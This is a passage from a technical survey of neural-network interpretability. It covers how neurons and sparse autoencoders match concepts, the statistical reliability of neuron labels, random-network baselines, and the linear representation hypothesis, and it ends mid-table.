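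A neuron (r₁, r₂)-recognises a concept, with r₁ ≤ r₂, if it fires whenever the concept has support at level r₂ and does not fire whenever the concept lacks support at level r₁. A higher level is a stricter standard for the concept's presence. If the concept has support at r₁ but not at r₂, the neuron may or may not fire. When both values are 1, the neuron must fire exactly when every basic part is present.

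Suppose "human" has six parts: a head, a body, two arms and two legs. With r₁ = 1/3 and r₂ = 2/3, the neuron must fire when at least four parts are present and stay silent when fewer than two are. Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn build such a neuron by giving each part a weight of 1 and making the neuron fire when the total reaches

(r₁ + r₂)k / 2,

which here is 3. Four parts always reach this threshold and one part never does. With two parts the neuron happens to stay silent, and with three it happens to fire. Repeating the construction at each level gives a network that recognises the whole hierarchy.

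Their example of an incomplete human is Picasso's painting *Girl with a Mandolin*, which lacks a mouth and legs. If a human consists of a head (eyes and mouth) and a body (arms and legs), the painting has half the parts of each. A neuron with r₂ = 1/2 must therefore fire on the painting, while a neuron that requires every part must not.

The score depends on which basic parts are missing, as well as how many. Suppose a concept has three parts, each with three basic parts, and both r₁ and r₂ are 2/3. Four of the nine basic parts are enough to support the concept if two belong to one part and two to another. Five are not enough if three belong to one part and one to each of the others, because only one part then has support.

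The convex hull condition shows that no single ReLU neuron reading the nine basic parts directly can separate this concept. If each picture is written as nine ones and zeros, all the four-part instances average to 4/9 in every position, and all the five-part non-instances average to 5/9. The empty picture, with 0 in every position, is also a non-instance. The point with 4/9 everywhere lies on the line between the empty picture and the point with 5/9 everywhere, so it belongs to the hulls of both the instances and the non-instances. Adding a second layer solves the problem because the first layer can then check each group. Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn prove more generally that recognising two-level concepts with tolerance for noise takes at least two layers.

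Their model is much simpler than a trained image network. It assigns one neuron to each concept, allows no shared parts, and ignores where the parts are, so a face with the mouth above the eyes would count as complete. Applying the definition to a trained network would also require labels for the parts in each input. Broden labels 234 kinds of part, which would be enough to test the definition on some objects, but it is unclear what the parts of a concept such as sarcasm would be.

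## Telling a real match from chance with limited data

A claim that a neuron matches a concept usually concerns a whole distribution of inputs, such as photographs in general, but researchers can check it only on a sample. A neuron with no connection to dogs may happen to fire on most of the dogs in a small sample. The more neurons and concepts a researcher compares, the more likely some pair will match this well by chance.

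### How far a sample score can be from the true score

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat naming a neuron as machine learning in reverse. Ordinary training searches for a network that reproduces fixed human labels, while naming searches a list of concepts for the one that best fits a fixed neuron. Both searches maximise a score on a sample, so the usual bounds on how well a classifier generalises also apply to the concept chosen for a neuron.

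For one concept chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far its accuracy on n independent inputs can stray from its true accuracy. The probability of an error of r or more is at most 2·exp(−2nr²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for r gives

r = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

A search over M concepts has M chances to go wrong. If each concept has at most a δ/M chance of a misleading score, the chance that any of them has one is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every sample score is therefore within

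r = √( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

of the true score. For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, ln(2M/δ) is ln(40,000), or about 10.6, and r is about 0.023. The winner's sample score could be too high by r and the best concept's score too low by r, so the winner's true accuracy is at most 0.046 below the best on the list.

The length of the list has little effect on r because it appears inside a logarithm. With one concept, r would be 0.014, and with a million, 0.030. The number of inputs matters much more, and most scores don't use all of them. IoU excludes inputs that neither show the concept nor fire the neuron, so n counts only the rest. If only 100 of the 10,000 inputs remain, r is about 0.23, and a measured IoU of 0.3 is compatible with any true value from 0.07 to 0.53. Reducing r to 0.05 would take about 2,100 such inputs, or about 210,000 inputs in total if the same 1% count.

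(The table of rates in the paper puts shares of the dataset where the IoU formula needs counts. Taken literally, a share of 0.01 would give an error bound of 23 for a score that cannot exceed 1. The paper's appendix derives the rate for recall with a count, and notes that precision and IoU work the same way.)

Yan and colleagues compared the scores on simulated data. In both of their settings the neuron fires on 5% of inputs. The common concept also covers 5%, and the neuron fires on three-fifths of its instances. The rare concept covers 0.1%, and the neuron fires on nine-tenths of its instances. For 10,000 inputs and 1,000 candidates, the formulas give these error bounds:

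| Score | Inputs that count | Common concept | Rare concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Precision | Those that fire the neuron | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| IoU | Those that fire it or show the concept | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Recall | Those that show the concept | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| AUC | Slightly fewer than show the concept | 0.11 | 0.73 |

Across 1,000 simulated datasets, the actual errors mostly followed this pattern. Accuracy converged fastest in both settings, and recall and AUC had much larger errors than precision and IoU for the rare concept. For the common concept, AUC converged faster than its bound suggests. When Yan and colleagues simulated a search over 1,000 candidates, the gap between the chosen concept and the best one shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the error takes about four times as many inputs. They had no formula for correlation, but its error fell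 at a similar rate in simulation.

Accuracy estimates converge quickly, but this helps little with rare concepts. If a neuron and a concept each cover 0.1% of the inputs and never overlap, the accuracy is still 0.998, which is too close to a perfect match's 1.0 to tell apart with an error bound of 0.023.

### Resampling the data

A neuron's name can also depend on which photographs the sample happens to include. As Yan and colleagues increased the number of photographs from 100 to 50,000, the name for one neuron in ResNet-50 changed between "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage".

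To measure this instability, they use the bootstrap. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, so that some photographs appear more than once and others not at all, and name the neuron again. After 100 runs, they collect the concepts, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for at least 95 runs. This gives the neuron a short list of candidate concepts instead of a single name.

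They applied the procedure to network dissection and to CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and captions to judge which concepts apply to each image. The table gives the average share of runs that returned the most frequent name, followed by the average number of names needed to cover 90% of the runs.

| Network | Network dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79%, 2.1 names | 67%, 3.1 names |
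| ViT-B/16 | 91%, 1.3 names | 51%, 5.9 names |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 28%, 7.0 names | 54%, 5.6 names |

This 90% is a share of the runs, not the probability that the set contains the right concept. The experiment could not measure that probability because nobody knows the right concept for these neurons.

Yan and colleagues do offer a theoretical guarantee, on the assumptions that the right concept is on the list and that its true score beats every other by some margin Δ. Suppose that each run picks a wrong concept with probability at most 5%. If a set that accounts for 95 of the 100 runs omitted the right concept, at least 95 runs must have gone wrong, which would be almost impossible if the runs were independent. But all 100 runs resample the same dataset, and if that dataset is misleading, most of them will go wrong together. (The paper also prints two different formulas for the guarantee.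 In this example, the one in the main text gives 0.44 and the one in the appendix gives almost zero.)

The margin is also hard to reach. For an error rate of 5% per run, the bound requires Δ to be 2r, which is 0.46 for IoU with 100 relevant inputs. The best filters in the original network dissection paper had a total IoU of only about 0.3.

A neuron's name can stay the same across resamples of one dataset and still be wrong. Resampling the Quora questions would probably have given "songs" as the theme of neuron 221 in BERT every time, but the neuron's apparent theme was different in other datasets.

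### Separation by chance

If a linear probe makes no errors on a sample, a single neuron could separate the concept there. In a space with many dimensions, though, a perfect probe often exists even for random labels. Thomas Cover worked out how often in 1965. Take n points in d dimensions, in general position, which means that no d + 1 of them lie on one hyperplane. Of the 2ⁿ ways to label them as positive or negative, a flat boundary can produce

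2 · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)].

The proof adds the points one at a time. Each way of splitting the old points gives at least one way of splitting the enlarged set. It gives two if the boundary can pass through the new point without changing the old split, because a slight shift can then put that point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a fixed point removes one dimension, so the number of old splits that give two new ones equals the number of ways to split the old points in d − 1 dimensions. Repeating this argument produces the sum.

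For four points on a line, the formula gives 2 · (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings. These are the seven nonempty subsets that a single neuron can pick out, plus the empty set.

Dividing the formula by 2ⁿ gives the probability that a flat boundary can separate a random labelling of n photographs. This equals the probability of getting at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. DINOv3's vectors have 768 dimensions, so d is 768. With 769 photographs there are 768 tosses, which can't produce more than 768 heads, so a flat boundary can separate every labelling. With 1,538 photographs there are 1,537 tosses, and getting at most 768 heads is exactly as likely as getting at least 769, so a random labelling is separable half the time. The probability falls abruptly, from above 99.9% with 1,400 photographs to below 0.01% with 1,700.

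These figures are averages over all labellings, most of which mark about half the points as positive. Rare concepts can be easier to separate. For instance, a single positive point is separable from any number of other points if it lies outside their convex hull.

Separation is even easier with units made of several neurons. A ReLU unit can separate a concept with finitely many instances whenever the convex hull of those instances contains no non-instance. In a 768-dimensional space, the hull of 768 or fewer points lies in a hyperplane, and if all the points are in general position, no other point lies in the hull. Some unit can therefore separate any 768 arbitrarily chosen photographs from the rest of a collection of any size, though it might need a great many neurons.

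Testing a probe on new inputs exposes most boundaries that fit the training data by chance, because the activations can't predict random labels for new inputs. This check is less reliable for language data, because the same words recur in the training and test text and a probe can memorise a label for each word. John Hewitt and Percy Liang addressed this in 2019 with control tasks. They gave each word a random label, used the same label every time the word appeared, and trained the probe to predict it. A probe that does well on this task can memorise, so its success on a real task such as identifying parts of speech is weaker evidence about what the network represents. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and found low selectivity for popular probes on the language model ELMo. Probes on ELMo's first layer identified parts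 of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second layer, but the second-layer probes were much more selective.

### The best of many

A researcher who looks for an existing neuron instead of training a probe has less freedom to fit the sample, but searching a large dictionary restores much of that freedom. Suppose 10 of 20 photographs show dogs, and each neuron has an independent 50% chance of firing on each photograph. The chance that a given neuron fires on exactly the dog photographs is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Among 2²⁰ such neurons, the expected number of perfect matches is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%. Neurons in a real SAE are not independent and fire less often, but researchers do search dictionaries of that size.

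The bound for lists of concepts extends to this kind of search if M counts every comparison. Comparing 1,000 concepts with 73,728 neurons gives about 74 million pairs, which raises the error bound for an IoU based on 100 relevant inputs from 0.23 to 0.33. Searching roughly 15 billion formulas for a compositional explanation of a single neuron would raise it to 0.37.

Splitting the data avoids the correction because the researcher chooses the pair on one half and scores it on the other, where it is the only candidate. With 50 relevant inputs in the second half, the bound is 0.19 despite the smaller sample. The score for the chosen pair is unbiased, but the researcher may have missed a better pair.

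*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, by Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, uses a significance test instead. Their method, INVERT, labels a neuron with the concept that has the highest AUC. AUC is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney U statistic, so they can calculate a p-value, the probability that an unrelated neuron would have an AUC at least as far from 0.5. For one neuron in a vision transformer, a poor explanation had a p-value of 0.35, while all of INVERT's explanations had p-values below 0.005.

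This p-value is correct for a concept chosen in advance, but INVERT chooses the best of 1,473 candidates, which are the 1,000 ImageNet classes and 473 broader categories. Even if none of them had anything to do with the neuron, about 74 would have p-values below 0.05 on average, and about seven below 0.005. The simplest correction is to divide the 0.05 threshold by 1,473. For a class with 50 of the 50,000 photographs, this raises the AUC needed for significance from 0.58 to 0.67. Longer formulas would require a larger correction because there are more of them to choose from.

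Small concepts are also more likely to score highly by chance in such a search. For an unrelated neuron, the AUC of a 50-photograph class has a standard deviation of about 0.041, compared with 0.004 for a category of 5,000. Bykov and colleagues found that single classes usually had the highest AUC unless concepts had to meet a minimum size, although this may be partly because some neurons really do specialise in single classes.

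INVERT identified the correct class for 73% to 87% of the output neurons in three ImageNet classifiers, compared with 19% to 20% for network dissection. Output neurons have a correct answer, but a hidden neuron may not match any concept on the list, and INVERT's top-ranked concept would then be a poor match. A significance test would not rule this out, because an AUC of 0.67 can be highly significant even when the neuron detects the concept poorly.

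### Untrained networks and random neurons

Statistical tests compare a match with what an unrelated neuron would produce. Researchers can also compare it with what an untrained network produces. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which standard analyses of a dead salmon's brain scan found regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper argues that probes, SAEs and other methods can explain networks with random weights as plausibly as trained ones, and that researchers should test each finding against an explicit alternative hypothesis.

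Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison for Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models, on the same models before any training, and on copies whose weights were replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's usual vector. They then had Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 neurons from each SAE and tested whether it could distinguish correctly marked activating tokens from incorrectly marked ones.

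In the largest model, the explanations scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained one, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in smaller models. In the trained networks, neurons in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas most neurons in the random networks still responded to only one token or a few.

These matches are real rather than sampling errors, but they are not evidence of learning. A neuron that fires on every "Wednesday" and on nothing else separates that word from others even in an untrained network, because random weights can preserve differences between tokens that are already present in the input. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score for explanations does not establish that SAEs have found what trained models learned, not that SAEs miss it. They tested one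 family of models and one text collection.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. One version had fixed random decoder weights. A "soft-frozen" version let the decoder weights move only a limited distance from their random starting values. A third had fixed random encoder weights and learned only the thresholds and the decoder. On Gemma-2-2B, the soft-frozen version averaged 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE.

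The two decoder baselines don't directly limit activation sets, which depend on the encoder. Even the soft-frozen decoder can still learn, because its weights only have to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which allows a learned component of up to 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. The random-encoder version is the relevant test of whether arbitrary half-spaces match concepts, and it did clearly worse, with only about 30% of its neurons having interpretability scores above 0.7.

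The SAE with random directions came closer to the trained SAE when Korznikov and colleagues chose the best neuron for each concept. In one comparison, its best neuron predicted the concept with an accuracy of 0.65, against 0.70 for the trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing. They attribute such scores to the size of the dictionary, since some of 73,728 random directions will happen to line up with a given concept. Testing on new data would not rule out this kind of chance match, because the chosen neuron really does correlate with the concept.

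### Tests with known answers

With artificial data, researchers can check a match directly because they know which concepts are present in each input. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate 768-dimensional activation vectors from 16,384 artificial concepts. Each concept has its own direction, and each vector is a weighted sum of the directions of the concepts present, of which there are about 34 on average. Some concepts are narrower versions of others, as poodles are of dogs, and some tend to occur together.

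One study trained SAEs with 4,096 neurons, paired each neuron with the concept whose direction was closest to its decoder direction, and compared when the two were active. The best SAE design reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes trained on the labels of the 4,096 most frequent concepts averaged 0.974, so more accurate boundaries existed than the ones the SAEs learned. Allowing more neurons to fire per input raised recall and lowered precision.

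The benchmark has four times as many concepts as an SAE has neurons, so no SAE could give each concept its own neuron. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because they expect real language models to contain more concepts than any SAE has neurons. They acknowledge that real concepts may not all be directions, and that nobody knows how many there are or how strongly they overlap. The benchmark is therefore better for exposing a faulty method than for predicting how well a method will work on a real model.

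An SAE still needs such a check even if it reconstructs its input well. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 artificial concepts with very unequal frequencies. All four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the vectors, but Top-K recovered 43% of the concepts and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the benchmarks on artificial data. He trained 35 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the 16,384 concepts and added a perfect one, built from the correct answers. The perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal, a benchmark that switches off the neurons linked to a misleading cue and measures how much a biased classifier improves.

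Sparse probing, which predicts a concept from a few chosen neurons, did better. With one neuron per concept, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones. Their correlation with F1 was only 0.31, probably because the probe learns its own threshold, so firing too often doesn't lower a neuron's score.

To measure noise, Chanin ran each benchmark five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation for one-neuron sparse probing was 0.009. He calculated that two SAEs tested once each must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. In the headline comparison by Korznikov and colleagues on this benchmark, a partly random SAE scored 0.69 and a trained one scored 0.72, a difference of 0.03. They used different SAEs and repeated some of their training runs, so Chanin's threshold does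 not apply exactly, but a real difference of that size could easily go undetected in a single run. The threshold is 0.004 on a newer version of the benchmark, which has 113 datasets instead of five.

Retraining an SAE adds more noise to its scores than retesting it does. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design from three random starting points each. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. On the original one-neuron sparse probing benchmark, a different variant scored best for each of the three starting points.

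## Concepts as directions instead of sets

Each artificial concept in SynthSAEBench has a direction in activation space. Many researchers expect the same of high-level concepts in real networks, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. For example, "male or female" would be one direction, and moving an activation vector along it would change only that concept. On this view, the direction is the representation, and the set of inputs whose activations lie far along it is only a consequence.

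Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three claims that are all called the linear representation hypothesis. The first is that the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" is parallel to the difference between those for "queen" and "king". The second is that a linear probe can measure a concept. The third is that adding a suitable vector changes a concept without changing others. They prove how the three claims are related at the output end of a language model.

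### Pairs that differ only in the concept

A language model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x) and stores a vector γ(y) for each word y. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)).

Park and colleagues define a concept as anything that can change while everything else stays the same. For example, changing "male or female" turns "king" into "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but "English or French" and "English or Russian" are not causally separable.

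A vector γ_W represents the concept W among the word vectors if, for every pair, the difference between the two words is a positive multiple of γ_W. The link to measurement takes one line, because the normalising constant cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x)·γ_W.

The positive number α can differ between pairs, but the direction is the same for all of them, so γ_W works as a linear probe. If French texts were mostly about men, a trained probe for gender could learn to rely on the language, a problem γ_W avoids.

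W also has a matching vector for contexts, λ_W. Changing "He is the monarch of England" to "She is the monarch of England" changes the probability of W but not of any concept separable from it. λ_W represents W if the difference between two such contexts is always a positive multiple of λ_W. Park and colleagues show that λ_W·γ_W is then positive and λ_W·γ_Z is zero for every concept Z separable from W. Adding cλ_W to a context therefore raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by cα λ_W·γ_W and leaves the odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged.

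The two vectors belong to different spaces, and training constrains only the dot products between vectors in one space and vectors in the other. For any invertible matrix A, replacing γ(y) with Aγ(y) and λ(x) with A⁻ᵀλ(x) leaves every prediction unchanged but can change the angle between two concept directions. For example, a matrix that adds the second coordinate to the first keeps (1, 0) and turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), so a right angle becomes 45°. An ordinary cosine similarity between concept directions is therefore hard to interpret.

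Park and colleagues instead look for an inner product that makes causally separable concepts orthogonal. If enough separable concepts exist to span the space, this causal inner product converts each γ_W into its λ_W, so word pairs are enough to find a steering vector. To estimate it, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary, and use

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

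where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Other inner products also meet their conditions, and they have no principle for choosing among them.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, Meta's language model. For 26 of them, word pairs aligned with the concept's direction more closely than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The French–Spanish direction distinguished Wikipedia passages in the two languages, while the male–female direction did not. Adding the female vector to the model's representation of the context "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word, and adding a larger multiple of the vector pushed "king" out of the top five.

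The definition depends on pairs of words that differ in exactly one respect. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) objects that truthfulness has no such pairs, and that a single pair can fit several concepts. The theorems also do not cover the intermediate layers, where researchers usually train SAEs. Other work uses the term "linear representation hypothesis" more loosely. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists papers that invoke the hypothesis to justify linear probes, SAEs or steering vectors.

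*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a whole family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same. The set criteria avoid part of this problem. If a matrix A transforms the activation vectors, a neuron with weights A⁻ᵀw fires on exactly the inputs on which the old neuron fired, since

(A⁻ᵀw)·(Ax) + b = w·x + b.

Whether a neuron could detect or separate a concept therefore does not depend on the choice of inner product.

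### Categories and hierarchies

"Animal" has no natural opposite, so word pairs do not determine its direction. A later paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), gives such a concept a vector with a definite length. Adding the animal vector ℓ to a context should make animal words more likely without favouring "dog" over "tiger". The log odds between those two words change in proportion to ℓ·(g(dog) − g(tiger)), where g(y) is the vector for word y after a transformation that turns the causal inner product into an ordinary dot product. So ℓ·g must be the same for both words and for every other animal. It must also have a single, lower value for all non-animals, such as "flower" and "car". In slides for the same paper, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) set the scale so that ℓ·g(y) equals ‖ℓ‖² for every animal.

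If this held exactly, a threshold between the two values would separate animal words from the rest of the vocabulary. The condition is much stronger than separation, because separation allows the totals for "dog" and "tiger" to differ as long as both are positive.

A category with several values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, is represented by a polytope, the convex hull of the vectors for its values. (Its corners are concepts, not inputs as in the hulls used for separation.) Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) add in *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs* that the polytope is a simplex if the model can give the values any combination of probabilities. Three values then form a triangle, and four form a tetrahedron.

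When concepts are directions, a hierarchy appears as a right angle, with the vector for "animal" orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". If "animal" is (2, 0), for instance, "mammal" could be (2, 1) and "bird" (2, −1), so that moving from bird to mammal does not change the animal coordinate. In the set account, the same hierarchy is inclusion, since every mammal is an animal. Park and colleagues report support for their geometry in Gemma and LLaMA-3, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) finds the right angle at every layer it examines, with an average cosine similarity of 0.72 between a concept and its parent.

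The evidence is weaker than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the orthogonality and the polytopes appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. A short calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors, after centring and rescaling so that the d coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The dot product of two unrelated words then averages zero, and that of a word with itself averages d. Let a parent concept consist of n words chosen at random, and a child of m of those n. The parent's dot product with itself averages

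n·d / n² = d/n,

and its dot product with the child averages

m·d / (nm) = d/n.

The parent is therefore orthogonal, on average, to the difference between child and parent, even though the words have nothing in common. An angle near 90° is evidence about meaning only if it is closer to 90° than random groups of the same size would produce. The pattern could also be genuine without requiring a special mechanism for hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces it to which words appear together.

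### One direction, many sets

A single direction yields a different set of inputs at each threshold, just as the earlier neuron matched "dog" at one threshold and "dog or wolf" at another. Omitting the threshold suits a graded concept such as "hot", because the direction still ranks inputs from cooler to hotter without a cutoff for where "hot" begins. A set criterion requires that cutoff before a neuron can be tested for a match. However, the direction alone doesn't determine which inputs are hot, so misses and false alarms are undefined.

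One set is also compatible with many directions. If the only instance of a concept lies at (2, 0) and the only non-instance at (0, 0), neurons pointing along (1, 0) and (1, 5) can both separate them, despite being 79° apart. A neuron with a perfect F1 might therefore point at a large angle to the vector that would change the concept.

### More directions than dimensions

A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in two dimensions, which cannot all be orthogonal, so changing one inevitably affects others. Language models presumably need far more concepts than any layer has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, they store the extra concepts along nearly orthogonal directions, which works if few concepts are active at once.

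There is plenty of room for such directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the standard argument. Fill m vectors with random entries of ±1/√d, so that each has length 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given pair has a dot product larger than μ in size is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so some choice of vectors keeps every pair within μ as long as

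m < exp(dμ²/4).

In 4,096 dimensions, this guarantees about 28,000 directions for μ = 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ for μ = 0.2.

Storing concepts is easier than reading them back. Garg and colleagues write the activation vector as a sum z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ, where zᵢ is the value of concept i, aᵢ is its representation vector and at most k of the m values are nonzero. They call this linear representation. Linear accessibility is the further requirement that each concept have a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with the activation vector is within ε of zᵢ. The number of dimensions needed depends on the kind of readout:

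| Readout | Dimensions, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Any method | k·log(m/k) are enough |
| Linear | k²·log m are enough |
| Linear | (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary |

The result for unrestricted readout is a classical one from compressed sensing, and it guarantees exact recovery of the values. The linear bounds assume values between −1 and 1 and a fixed ε, and they require correct readings for every combination of k active concepts. The lower bound also requires ε to exceed √5·k^(3/2)/√m.

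The upper bound follows from the random vectors. If each concept's own direction serves as its probe, every other active concept adds an error of at most μ, so the total error stays below kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps it below ε. For a million concepts and ε = 0.5, this construction needs about 22,000 dimensions when ten concepts are active and about 88,000 when 20 are. These numbers are for the worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign. A trained network could need fewer dimensions if the combinations of concepts that cause large errors rarely occur.

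The lower bound comes from the matrix of all dot products bᵢ·aⱼ, which has rank at most d and must have diagonal entries close to 1. If a matrix has low rank and such a diagonal, every large enough block of it must also have sizeable entries off the diagonal. Counting those entries shows that, if d is too small, some probe responds with magnitude more than ε/k to at least 2k other concepts. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so when those k concepts are active together, the responses add up to an error of more than ε.

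Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to yes-or-no concepts that linear classifiers must detect, and conclude that a bias and an activation function add little capacity. The earlier capacity bound for dictionaries counts groups of neurons and leaves out this limit on the activation space itself.

Only the dot products between one concept's probe and another's representation vector have to be small, so two representation vectors can point in similar directions. For example, if "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1), the vectors are 45° apart, but the probes (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" recover both values exactly. Garg and colleagues prove that a concept's probe and representation vectors can be almost perpendicular to each other, unless both have lengths close to 1. This explains how an SAE's encoder and decoder can have different directions for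 the same concept. The encoder's direction helps determine the activation set, and the decoder's direction is the one the concept adds to the activation vector.

When there are more directions than dimensions, several dictionaries might account for the same activations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which one stands out. A dictionary is efficient if reducing either its size or the number of directions it uses per input requires increasing the other. If each activation vector combines at most K directions from a well-behaved dictionary, and the data include a rich enough variety of combinations, then any other efficient dictionary for the same activations uses at least 2K directions on some input.

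### Seven days on a circle

Bounds on linear readout assume a minimum gap between the readings for a concept's presence and absence. Without that requirement, two dimensions are enough for any number of concepts that never occur together. If the concepts are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, a neuron that points at one of them can fire for that one alone. With 1,000 concepts, though, the neuron's weighted input would be only 0.00002 higher for its own concept than for the neighbouring ones.

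Language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle. With only seven days, a single threshold can separate each day from the rest. If the days are evenly spaced unit vectors, a unit-length neuron whose weights point in Monday's direction has a dot product of 1 with Monday and 0.62 with Sunday and Tuesday, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the other six days. Every day can have such a neuron, but "day of the week" as a whole is not one direction, because projecting the circle onto a line gives the week two ends and can put different days in the same place. Along Monday's direction, for example, Sunday and Tuesday land on the same point.

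*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs to find circular representations of days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday. The paper concludes that some features are irreducibly multidimensional and that the circles represent time as continuous.

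A circle is a simple manifold, a curved line or surface on which each position could stand for a value of the concept. Interest in manifolds has grown, and Bhalla and colleagues (2026) make recovering them a goal of feature discovery. But researchers usually fit the curve through a few observed points and assume that the positions between them are also meaningful. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested that assumption for weekdays, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B.

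They moved the activation vector around the fitted ring in equal steps at an early layer. The model's predictions barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly between weekdays. At a late layer, the predictions changed more smoothly. The later layers' sensitivity to small changes had seven minima, one per day, each extending inwards and outwards from the ring. This pattern weakened but persisted when they excluded the weekday words from the output, so the existence of seven separate words does not fully explain it.

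"Late on Monday" lies only slightly towards Tuesday, which is weak evidence that the stretches between days stand for times of day. Explicit clock times shifted a weekday by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. A phrase such as "very rainy" caused shifts about as large as the clock times did. Almost all the variation between clock hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the ring. Moving along the ring had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, whereas moving along the part of the late-minus-early difference outside that plane changed it by one to two hours. Weekdays in ordinary web text also formed seven clusters with little between them.

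Seven sets therefore describe the representation of this concept better than a continuous ring does, although a list of separate activation sets would leave out their circular order, which is also a fact about the network. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether other manifolds would fail the same test, including those for continuous quantities such as a model's degree of belief.

### Regions, cones and lattices

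Several proposals lie between a bare direction and an arbitrary set. A concept activation vector comes from a linear classifier, which also defines a half-space. A concept activation region replaces the flat boundary with a curved one, so the concept no longer has a single direction. One can also fit a normal distribution to the concept's activation vectors and keep the points where its density exceeds a cutoff. These points form an ellipsoid, which is bounded, unlike a half-space. The ellipsoid is also convex, so ReLU units can approximate it as closely as desired. A mixture of several normal distributions can produce a nonconvex region, for which that guarantee fails.

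*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) derives sets from directions. Each attribute, such as "can fly", has a direction ℓ and a threshold τ, and an object with vector v has the attribute if v·ℓ ≥ τ. A concept is a list of attributes, and its region contains the points that satisfy all of them. Apart from the boundary, this region is the activation set of a ReLU unit with one neuron per attribute. To allow for uncertainty, Xiong converts v·ℓ − τ into a probability with a logistic curve of steepness α. The points with a probability of at least δ still form a half-space, with the threshold moved to τ + ln(δ/(1 − δ))/α.

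The sets then form a lattice in the sense of formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that pairs each group of objects with the attributes they share. A small table is enough to show the idea:

| Animal | Flies | Has feathers | Has talons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
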